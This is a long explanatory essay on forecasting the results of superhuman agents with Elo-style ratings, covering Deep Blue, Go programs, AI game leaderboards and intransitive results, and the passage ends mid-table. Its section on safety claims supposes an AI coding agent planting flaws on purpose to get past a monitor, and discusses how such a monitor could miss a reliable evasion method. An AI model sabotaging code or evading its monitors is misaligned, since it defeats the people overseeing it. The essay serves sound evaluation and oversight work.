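# Forecasting what superhuman agents achieve without predicting how they act

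## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being confident of the result it will reach. The usual example is an amateur playing a strong chess program, who has little idea what it will play next but is almost certain that it will win. Rating systems, such as chess's Elo system, express this confidence about the result as a number. AI safety researchers care about this because an evaluator who is worse at a task than the AI system under test cannot check each action against what a competent person would have done. Forecasts of results may be the best evidence that evaluator can get.

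Vingean uncertainty is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes Vinge's conclusion that an author who invents a mind greater than his own cannot work out what it would do. The entry rejects the further claim that nothing can be known about such a mind.

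### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a match in May 1997. Anyone able to predict its every move could have played as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its play when they built it to be better at chess than themselves, but they still knew it was searching for a win.

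Confidence in the result depends on how far ahead the agent is. Deep Blue's team was very sure the machine would beat them. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that he had seen Murray Campbell, the team's best player, beat Deep Blue's predecessor only once. The team was much less sure about Kasparov. Campbell had gone into the 1996 match thinking the machine would be about as good as the champion, and after the loss the whole team nodded when the interviewer asked whether an easy win was only a matter of time. Outsiders were more doubtful. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reported that before the rematch, most experts expected Kasparov to take at least four points out of six.

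A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue perfectly by working through its program on paper. That is nearly right in principle, which is why the entry speaks of prediction "without machine aid". But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and normally took three minutes over a move, so a person working through one position a second would need more than a thousand years for a single move. Even rerunning the program on the same hardware could give a different result, because the parallel search introduced some randomness, as Deep Blue's chip designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, told Scientific American.

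Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Kasparov's computer adviser told the New York Times, in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), that the commercial program Fritz reproduced 80% of Deep Blue's moves in the match within a minute or so. It took six to eight hours to find most of the rest and never found about 1%. But Campbell recalled, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), that the programs then running on personal computers were "trivial opponents" for Deep Blue. Predicting most of a player's moves apparently helps little if the remaining few decide the game.

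Arbital's thought experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. An amateur plays against Deep Blue, and before each of Deep Blue's turns she writes down a probability for every legal move. She can always be calibrated, meaning that moves she assigns 10% are played about one time in ten. If there are 20 legal moves, for example, she can assign 5% to each. She will probably do a little better than equal probabilities, since she can assign less to moves that lose a piece for nothing.

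A second opponent, RandomBlue, has no chess knowledge of its own. In every position, it picks a move at random using the probabilities the amateur assigned to Deep Blue's moves. If she gave a certain bishop move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore always the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the same example with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. He pointed out that the randomized player must be weaker even than the amateur, because she would play the best move she could see, while the randomized player makes that move only as often as she thought the champion would.

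The amateur can be unsure of each move and still be confident of the result, even though probabilities for every move in every position would seem to fix the probability of every complete game, and so of every result. Suppose a game will pass through ten critical positions, each with two plausible moves, one of which loses. The amateur cannot tell which move loses, so she gives each 50%, but she is 99% sure that Deep Blue will find the right one each time. Deep Blue then survives all ten positions with probability 0.99^10, about 90%. RandomBlue survives them with probability 0.5^10, about one in a thousand.

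She can hold these beliefs only because she does not know which moves are good. With unlimited computing power she would work that out, her 50% would become 99% on the right move, and a RandomBlue drawing from the new list would play as well as Deep Blue. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one already knows. Nobody has it, so a real forecaster's beliefs about the result can contain information that her beliefs about the moves lack.

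The difference is clearest when a move surprises her. Deep Blue scores the available moves and plays the one with the highest score. If she expected move x and it plays z, it must have scored z above every other move, including x. Move x may have been worse than she thought, but since z also beat all the other moves, it probably has some merit that she missed, and she should now expect to lose faster. When RandomBlue plays the same z, it has only picked at random a move she rated low. She has no reason to change that rating, so her prospects have improved.

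Professional Go players took some moves by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for mistakes, but they were wrong, according to a text from the Future of Life Institute. Deep Blue's builders had the same experience with their program. Campbell described moves that upset the team and that they blamed on a bug. After a long investigation, they found that these were the only moves that did not lose or badly damage the position. Once the team had debugged the program, he said, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

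In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue suddenly played a terrible move and its team resigned. In the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell explains that a bug had made the program play at random, so for one move Deep Blue was something like RandomBlue. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team sat up that night looking for the logic in the move. In the second game Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn, and Campbell's theory is that he had come to overestimate the machine. Kasparov's aide, speaking for him, called it ridiculous that the random move had any effect, and blamed a very strong move in the second game that Kasparov had not thought a computer would play. Whoever is right about Kasparov's state of mind, a surprising move is evidence of an agent's strength only to the extent that it came from the search that made the agent strong.

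### What the confidence rests on

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* uses a drive to the airport to show what a forecaster needs to know. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict any of the turns her friend will make, but she is still confident of arriving. She needs to believe that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there, and knows the city. She does not need to know the city herself, or even where the drive starts.

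To predict the result of a chess game from an agent's skill, we must first assume that the agent is trying to win. This assumption covers only one goal in one game, and leaves open what else the agent might want or what it might damage along the way. Without it, we can't predict the result from skill, because a grandmaster who has decided to lose will lose.

The agent must also be better than its opponent, and Yudkowsky asks what "better" means to someone too weak to see the difference. Asked to guess the next move of Kasparov or of an ordinary grandmaster, he would give the same answer for both, whichever move looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger consists in how much probability he gives to a Kasparov win and how much to a draw or a loss. Game results are the obvious basis for that belief, and they can also prove it wrong. One commenter on the essay found this unsurprising,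 since a thermostat also lets people predict the temperature of a room without predicting when the heating will come on. The commenter added that Kasparov's record shows he can beat ordinary masters, so one predicts that he will. That seems right, and it is why a forecast can rely so heavily on past games.

Finally, the game has to be rich enough for greater skill to change the result. Two careful adults will draw every game of tic-tac-toe, and a superhuman machine could do no better against them, because they already know the best play. People are nowhere near that point in chess, but the same problem exists there to a small degree. Campbell told the Computer History Museum interviewer that a strong grandmaster who makes no mistakes in a game will probably draw it, however strong the opponent is. A stronger player wins because the opponent makes errors, so predicting a win partly means predicting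 that the opponent will make some.

### From confidence to a number

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Each player has one number. The gap between two players' numbers gives the stronger player's expected score, in the form most people now use, by

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

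For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. The same steps give the other rows:

| Rating gap | 10^(−gap/400) | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |

The expected score counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. A score of 0.76 could therefore mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. The formula cannot predict which, and the difference is large for anyone who cares mainly about losses.

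Elo's system, in this form, is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons. The model gives each agent a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is s_A/(s_A + s_B), so the odds are s_A to s_B. Setting each strength to 10^(rating/400) gives the Elo formula. The log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two agents' log-strengths, and each Elo point of advantage adds about 0.0058 to the log-odds.

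Adding 500 points to every agent's rating changes no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of agents whose games produced it. Rating gaps also add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, the model makes A a 10 to 1 favorite against C, even if the two have never met. This inference fails when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

On such a scale, "superhuman" means a rating above that of the best human in the same pool. Arbital's *Deep Blue* uses the word in this relative sense when it says the machine was the first to play superhuman chess, judged against the best player of the time. An agent rated one point above the world champion is superhuman, but its expected score against him is only 50.1%. By the same formula, Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of six imply a lead of about 58 rating points over Kasparov, though that estimate rests on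 only a handful of games. The experts who had expected Kasparov to score four out of six were in effect giving him a lead of about 120. Neither lead is large enough to make the result nearly certain. An expected score of 99% requires a lead of about 800 points, and 99.9% requires about 1,200.

Campbell did the same kind of calculation for a program rated 3,000, which he said would take 75% of the points against a player rated close to 2,800. Beyond 3,200, he thought ratings would become very hard to estimate. Once one side takes nearly every point, the size of the gap can be estimated only from the few points it drops, so games against humans provide the least data for the most confident forecasts.

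### What a safety claim asserts

A safety claim is a checkable assertion that a system will not cause a specific harm under specific conditions, usually with a probability. "The model is safe" is not a safety claim because it specifies neither a harm nor the conditions, so no result could count against it.

Suppose a company has an AI agent write its software and a second program, the monitor, look for flaws that the agent may have planted on purpose. Each planted flaw is a game, which the monitor wins if it catches the flaw. One possible claim about average results is that the monitor will catch at least 95% of the flaws the agent plants in ordinary coding tasks over the next year. To do that, the monitor needs an Elo rating a little over 500 points higher than the agent's, and a rating fitted to similar games is direct evidence of whether it has that lead.

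A worst-case claim might be that a planted flaw has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the monitor, whatever method the agent uses. A single method that reliably works would make this claim false, but if the agent never found it in the rated games, the monitor's rating would not reflect it. Deep Blue had roughly this kind of weakness. Three months before the rematch, its builders found that a fault in a new chip made it register a queen that was not on the board. If they had not fixed it in time, an opponent who knew which positions triggered the fault could have steered the game toward them. Campbell remarked that chess programs with horrendous errors in their code still tend to play reasonable moves, so a good record against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that no such error exists.

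## Stating the forecast and fitting the ratings

### Writing a forecast that can fail

"The monitor is better than the coding agent" and "the model is safe" are both too vague to test. A testable forecast might be that version 2 of the monitor, reading each code change once and writing at most 20,000 tokens, will catch 95% of the flaws that version 5 of the agent plants in 200 tasks from a fixed list. If the monitor's true catch rate is 95%, it will miss 17 or more of the 200 flaws only about 2% of the time, so a result that bad would be good evidence against the forecast. The evaluator should write down the forecast and the result that would count against it before running the first task.

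Every detail in the forecast can change the probability. One example is Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play each other at ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform's operators fix the model version, the prompts, the scoring rules and the software that reads the models' answers. A model enters the ratings as a new player if they change the software around it.

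The choice of game matters at least as much. Across all ten games, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 176 points, which predicts a score of 73%. In chess alone, it leads by 955 points, which predicts 99.6%. Moving first can also help. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, an advantage worth about 80 points. Game Arena therefore has each pair play both sides from the same random starting conditions.

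The computing budget can outweigh all of these. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) collects ratings for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. With 16,000 steps of search per move, its rating was 1,040 points higher than with 800 steps. That gap means odds of about 400 to 1, so a forecast about AlphaZero is of little use unless it specifies the search budget.

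### Fitting the ratings

Suppose A scores 75 points in 100 games against B. For any rating gap, the Elo formula gives the probability of that record. Maximum likelihood means choosing the gap that makes the record most probable. Here that gap is 191 points, which gives A an expected score of 75%.

With many agents, the best-fitting ratings are the ones at which every agent's expected total, added up over the games it played, equals the total it really scored. Game Arena finds them with a standard method that repeats one step. It replaces each agent's strength s_A with

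new s_A = W_A / Σ_j [N_Aj / (s_A + s_j)]

where W_A is A's total score and N_Aj is the number of games A played against opponent j. In the example, both strengths start at 1. A's new strength is 75/(100/2) = 1.5 and B's is 25/(100/2) = 0.5, so the ratio is 3 to 1, and 400 × log10(3) is 191. With only two agents, one step is enough. With more, the program repeats it until the strengths stop changing.

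This only works if games link all the agents, directly or through others. If A plays only B, and C plays only D, the results determine the rating gap within each pair but not the gap between the pairs. Adding 1,000 points to both A and B would not change the probability of any recorded result. The links must also include wins in both directions. If A has won every game, raising its rating always makes the record more probable, so the best-fitting rating is infinite.

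Rating software usually prints a finite number anyway, because it starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how much agents' strengths vary. The program that schedules Game Arena's matches uses a prior with a standard deviation of about 174 points. If A beats B in all 300 of their games, the fitted gap with that prior is about 840 points. Doubling the standard deviation raises the gap to about 1,040. The extra 200 points come entirely from the changed assumption, which readers can't detect from the rating alone.

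### How uncertain the ratings are

Ratings can be estimated from fewer games when the opponents are closely matched. The information in a game is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even game and 0.0099 for a game that one side has a 99% chance of winning, so it takes about 25 such games to measure the rating gap as precisely as one even game does.

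Plomecka and colleagues used the bootstrap to put a range around each rating. They drew a new set of games at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitted the ratings again. They did this 500 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating of 424, the range was 416 to 432.

The bootstrap has a serious weakness for safety work because it cannot reveal a failure that has not happened yet. If A never lost to B in the real games, it never loses to B in the resampled sets either. The bootstrap also goes wrong if the evaluator counts the same evidence more than once. In two team games, Game Arena's scheduler entered each match as four identical results. In simulations of one of these games, it ranked the wrong model ahead in 1.68% of the pairs it treated as at least 95% settled. When each match counted once, this fell to 0.26%.

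Even a correct range accounts only for luck in the games and assumes that the rating model is right. To test the model, an evaluator can leave some pairings out of the fit and predict their results. Suppose A beats B in 15 games out of 20, B beats C in 15 out of 20, and the evaluator leaves out the games between A and C. Each of the two results implies a rating gap of 191 points, which puts A 382 points above C, so the model predicts that A will score 90% against C.

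The 90% forecast is itself uncertain. With 20 games per link, the 95% range for the gap between A and C runs from about 130 to 630 points, which means an expected score anywhere from 68% to 97%. If A then scores only 12 out of 20 against C, the result is compatible with the low end of that range, even though a true 90% player would do so badly less than once in 2,000 tries. With 200 games per link, the range for the expected score narrows to between 85% and 93%, and a score of 60% over about 200 games would refute the model.

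In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) carried uncertainty through to the rankings in the same way for a different ranking method, α-Rank. They considered every table of average results that fitted the data and reported the range of rankings these tables produced. They also proved that the number of games needed to get the ranking right grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference in results, so halving the difference quadruples the number of games.

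The most lopsided pairings are the most useful ones to hold back when testing a forecast about a superhuman agent. An evaluator can rate the strongest agent using only its games against agents of similar strength, then predict its results against the weakest agents in the pool. Leaderboard operators have little reason to collect those games. Game Arena's scheduler cuts back on a pairing once confidence about which model is stronger exceeds 95%. Pairs of models rated within 40 points of each other played 96% of their allotted games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%.

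This policy works well for ranking. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed it on a complete chess tournament between 18 models, it used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and always found the same top five. But a safety claim requires the probability that the stronger side fails, and most of the games the policy skips are in the pairings where such failures would show up.

### What an unbroken record supports

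Suppose the stronger agent wins all n of its games. If its true chance of losing a game is q, the probability of this record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 straight wins, the loss rate could still be 1%, so the record supports a gap of at least about 800 points. The true gap may be much bigger, but supporting each further 400 points takes ten times as many straight wins, so 1,200 points takes 3,000 and 1,600 points takes 30,000. Similarly, a monitor would have to catch 3,000 planted flaws in a row to support the claim that it misses at most 1 in 1,000.

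Even then, the bound holds only if the games are independent and resemble the ones the claim is about. Two programs with no randomness, starting from the same position, will play the same game 300 times, which provides only one game's worth of evidence. If an opponent changes its methods after the test, the old games become less relevant, however many there were.

Facebook's Go program ELF OpenGo shows how little a short record can establish. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, but in a footnote they gave the lower bound that 20 wins support, which is 83.16%. (They used a slightly stricter convention than the 3/n rule, which gives 85%.) A win rate of 83.16% implies a lead of about 280 points, and they credited the program with 400. Even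 the lower figure doesn't establish a win rate against the world's best player, because the program didn't play that person.

### Two curves that agree until the tail

If direct games cannot establish a very large rating gap, we can add up smaller gaps instead. The result then depends on the shape of the curve that converts gaps into probabilities.

Elo's original system did not use the logistic formula. It assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, and the weaker side wins when its bad luck and the opponent's good luck fail to add up to the gap. In a game without draws, the two curves give the weaker side these chances:

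| Rating gap | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1,600 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 130 million |

A hypothetical ladder has nine agents, each rated 200 points above the one below. Every neighboring pair has played thousands of games, and the weaker agent has won 24% of them. Both curves fit these results equally well and put the top agent 1,600 points above the bottom one, but their predictions of how often the bottom agent would beat the top one differ by a factor of about 13,000.

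More games between neighbors can't show which curve is right. At a gap of 400 points, telling the curves apart with any confidence takes about 2,000 games. At 800 it is easier, since in 1,000 games the logistic curve predicts about ten losses for the stronger player and the normal curve about two. At 1,600, the evaluator would need tens of thousands of direct games, which the ladder was supposed to avoid.

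Both curves may also be wrong. On each, an agent's failures keep getting rarer as its lead grows, but some failures have nothing to do with skill. Deep Blue's random move came from a bug and would have been just as likely against an amateur. If an agent crashes and loses in one game out of 1,000, its loss rate will never fall below that, whatever its rating. Claims about rare failures lie in this part of the table, where the forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the game results.

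### Chaining through intermediate opponents

Wang and colleagues needed to know how strong KataGo was because their paper is mainly about an attack that beats it. KataGo was then the strongest public Go program, but they had no match against top humans to rate it from, so they estimated its strength from ELF OpenGo's. "Visits" are the positions a program examines before each move, and the ratings use a scale on which the top human was rated 3,845.

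| Program | How they reached the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | Assumed to be 400 points above the top human | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | About 150 points stronger | 4,395 |
| Early KataGo, 80,000 visits | About equal to ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
| Early KataGo, 1,600 visits | About 834 points weaker, by extrapolation | 3,561 |
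| Later KataGo, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games, so about 823 points weaker | 2,738 |

The last step is reliable because the weaker program won often enough to measure the gap. The first step is the assumption about the 20 games, and if that assumption sets the top rating too high, every rating below it is too high by the same amount. As a check, Wang and colleagues looked at an online Go server, where a slightly weaker version of KataGo, playing without search, ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player. This roughly fits their description of a 2,738 rating as that of a weak professional.

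Search then made KataGo superhuman. Its estimated rating rose to about 3,063 with 8 playouts (steps of search) per move and 4,500 with 512. The ratings of several KataGo networks followed roughly straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of search. But the rise from 8 to 512 playouts averaged about 800 points for each tenfold increase in search, while the rise from 1,600 to 80,000 visits in the table averaged about 490. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first slope would have overrated the program at high search.

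The same appendix has a more worrying example. Wang and colleagues wanted to rate a copy of AlphaZero with 800 search steps per move, which had never played a human or KataGo. They tried several anchors, including GnuGo and Pachi, two older Go programs with approximate human ranks. The last column below gives the score each rating predicts against the top human.

| Anchor | AlphaZero's rating | Expected score against the top human |
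|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 steps | 3,813 | 45% |
| Pachi, 100,000 steps | 3,419 | 8% |
| GnuGo | 3,174 | 2% |

The agent is the same in every row. A fourth chain, through the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, put the agent slightly above Lee. Depending on the anchor, the agent was rated either nearly the best Go player in the world or in the top 300.

One problem was that the anchors' human ranks were partly guesses, which the researchers then had to convert between rating systems with different formulas. Another was the size of the rating gaps. AlphaZero was 1,868 points above the weaker version of Pachi, which on the logistic curve means Pachi would score about one point in 47,000 games. No match of practical length could confirm that, and Wang and colleagues warned that the exact figure was unreliable.

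Shorter links reduce only some kinds of error. If each of nine links is off by about 30 points through luck, the errors partly cancel and the whole chain is off by about 90. If the errors come from a wrong curve, they all go in the same direction and add up to 270. It seems wise to build at least two chains through different opponents and treat any disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty.

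### Forecasting ratings from computing power

A chain of games can only rate an agent that exists. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tried to forecast ratings from the computing power used in training. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played about 700 million games between them. He anchored the ratings by setting MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to zero.

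Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from results on small ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more small boards. He also found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search during play, so a forecast has to include the amount of compute for both training and search.

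He noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, as if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Agents Slow Down*. Suppose A makes n attempts at a task, B makes m, all attempts are independent, and each player keeps its best. If there are no ties, the best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so it belongs to A with probability n/(n + m). A's odds of winning are then n to m, and the rating gap is 400 × log10(n/m). Under these conditions, repeated guessing gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task.

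The slope differs between games, so a forecaster can't use the slope from one game to forecast ratings in another. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and the board game Pentago. Ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase, and they leveled off when the agents came close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the slope was so much lower than in Hex.

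The trend can also reverse. In Neumann and Gros (2024), *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, networks for checkers and the African board game Oware improved with size up to a point, after which larger ones became weaker. A forecast based on the small networks would have been wrong even about the direction of change. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings. The likely cause is that games of checkers and Oware converge on a fairly small set of endings. The larger networks got better at these common late positions and worse at the early ones that mattered more.

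The best recent test of such forecasts is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), in which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues used two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get ratings without opponents, they had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They fitted a straight line to the ratings from smaller training runs and extended it to predict the ratings of the largest runs, which they had left out of the fit.

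With ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the line was about 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, it was about 80 points too high in both. If two agents are evenly matched, overrating one by 80 points raises its expected score from 50% to 61%. Part of the shortfall may come from the training runs, since the researchers could not check that they had chosen the best settings at that scale. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one at one budget and fell behind again at the next, a reversal that can't be seen in the overall line.

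An 80-point error is small compared with the disagreement between the two curves. On the logistic curve, it changes a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. Forecasting the rating from compute may be the easier half of the problem, at least when compute grows by a factor of 10 to 100. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) similarly found that forecasts of language models' success rates on a benchmark were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute.

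The gains from compute spent while working on a task are harder to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a piece of code, and rated the best solution found so far at each point. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is faster than repeated guessing would improve. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate, so an evaluator who extrapolated from the early slope would have overestimated the later ratings. A forecast should also state the budget of any human opponents, because people can keep improving with more time. On one programming contest problem, the ten best human contestants improved for days and overtook both agents in that comparison.

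*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rating can rise without limit, while the win rate against a fixed opponent can only approach 100%. Chess engines keep getting stronger, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Further rating gains soon stop mattering for a claim about average results, though they could still matter a great deal for a claim about rare failures.

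### Why perfect play has no single rating

If we knew the highest possible rating, we could put a limit on how far ahead any agent could be. In chess, though, the rating of perfect play depends on which perfect player we mean.

A perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Chess is probably a draw with best play on both sides, although nobody has proved it. If so, most reasonable first moves, and many poor-looking ones, keep the draw, and a perfect player could choose among them at random. One that did so throughout the game would often drift into passive positions that are still drawn, and a strong engine would have little trouble drawing with it.

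A second perfect player also never makes a mistake, but among the moves that keep the draw, it picks the one most likely to lead its opponent into one. Suppose both players face a pool of engines rated 3,500. If the first draws every game, its rating is 3,500. If the second wins 90% of its games and draws the rest, it scores 95%, and its rating is about 4,010. The two would still draw every game against each other.

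The first player's rating also depends on the pool of opponents. Against club players rated 1,800, it might win 80% of its games and draw the others, because weak players make mistakes even when they aren't under pressure. This 90% score implies a rating of about 2,180. No single rating can predict both this result and an even score against the engines.

A player willing to take risks might do better still against a particular opponent. If it knows that the opponent will overlook the right reply, it can win faster by playing a move that loses in theory. One version of the chess engine Leela specializes in starting without its queen against humans, and it usually wins even against strong players. The same players would easily beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines at normal chess, if it also started without its queen.

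Hex has no draws, but the problem remains. Under the rules Jones used, the first player wins with perfect play, so a perfect player who moves second starts in a theoretically lost position. Its results against imperfect opponents depend on which losing moves it chooses, which perfect play doesn't determine. Jones's zero point is therefore the rating of MoHex, and another perfect program could have scored differently against the same networks.

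## Testing whether one number per agent is enough

Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games and B beats C in 70% of theirs. Each result implies a rating gap of 147 points, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A 294 points above C and predicts that A will win 84.5% of their games. An evaluator can test this by having A and C play each other:

| A's win rate against C | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 84.5% | The model fits |
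| Any other figure above 70% | One number per agent may be enough, but with a different curve |
| 50% to 70% | The order is right, but no curve can give the right probabilities |
| Below 50% | The results run in a circle |

Additivity, the assumption that log-odds add up along a chain, holds only if A has an 84.5% chance of beating C. Transitivity is weaker and only requires A to be the favorite against C. If A's chance is 60%, the model gets the order right but the probability wrong. If it is 40%, the results are non-transitive, and no ranking of the three agents agrees with all of them.

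Very simple games can break additivity. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) simulates players who choose only between rock and scissors and settle ties with a coin. In one case, players A, B and C pick rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. A single number, the frequency of rock, still describes each player completely, but the chance of winning rises linearly with that number instead of following the logistic curve.

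A different curve can't fit the 60% result either. A's lead over C is bigger than its lead over B, so any curve on which a bigger lead means a better chance of winning must give A at least a 70% chance against C.

Agents can beat each other in a circle even if they don't adapt to their opponents. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) points out that "longer than" is always transitive for sticks, but "longer more often than" need not be. Suppose three coding agents rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on one kind of task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A does better than B on two of the three kinds, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two.

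### The triangle condition

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for ratings to work. A set of Elo ratings can reproduce every win probability in a pool only if, for every three agents,

log(p_AB/p_BA) + log(p_BC/p_CB) + log(p_CA/p_AC) = 0

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. If ratings do reproduce the probabilities, each term is a difference between two ratings, and the three differences cancel. The converse also holds. Give A a rating of zero and every other agent the rating that its results against A imply. This reproduces all of A's games, and the condition then guarantees that the gap between any other two agents is right as well.

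The sum is easier to read in rating points. If A beats C 60% of the time, the sum is 147 + 147 − 70 = 224 points. If A beats C only 40% of the time, the sum is about 365 points.

The condition is demanding because n agents have n(n − 1)/2 pairings but only n − 1 free ratings (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). For 20 agents, 19 ratings have to account for 190 win probabilities.

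### What the fit does when the condition fails

Rating software gives no warning when the triangles don't add up. With equal numbers of games in each pairing, it finds the ratings that match every agent's total score:

| Pairing | Observed | Fitted | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| A beats C | 60% | 70% | 40% | 57% |

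In the circular case on the right, the fit makes A the favorite against an agent it usually loses to. In rock-paper-scissors, the extreme case, all three moves get the same rating, so the model predicts 50% for every pairing, although paper always beats rock.

The ratings also depend on who plays whom. In the 60% case, A is 294 points above C if they never meet, 145 above if all pairings are equally common, and 70 above if A plays only C. Hamilton and colleagues proved that ratings always depend on the schedule when the triangle condition fails. Any fixed schedule that links all the agents leads to one set of ratings, but at least two schedules lead to different ones. Playing more games on the same schedule doesn't remove this dependence, and the bootstrap can't detect it if the resamples keep the same mix of pairings. A rating may therefore have a very narrow range and still be partly a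 product of the schedule. Game Arena's scheduler gives close pairings many more games than lopsided ones, which would affect the ratings wherever additivity fails.

### Adding a term for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split the log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a circular part. In the 60% case, the ratings put A 72.5 points above B and B 72.5 points above C. The circular part gives A a bonus of 74.7 points against B, B the same bonus against C, and C the same bonus against A. A's total advantage is then 72.5 + 74.7 = 147 points over B and 145 − 74.7 = 70 points over C. In the 40% case, the rating gaps between A and B and between B and C shrink to 25.6 points, and the bonus grows to 121.6.

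Multidimensional Elo, their extended rating system, stores the circular part as extra coordinates. In the simplest version, each agent has a rating r and a point (x, y) on a plane, and the log-odds that A beats B are

r_A − r_B + (x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B)

The added term changes sign when A and B swap places, as it must, and is zero if both points lie in the same direction from the center. Three agents with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle, behave like rock, paper and scissors.

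Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle in which each tended to beat the next. These included a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
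| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
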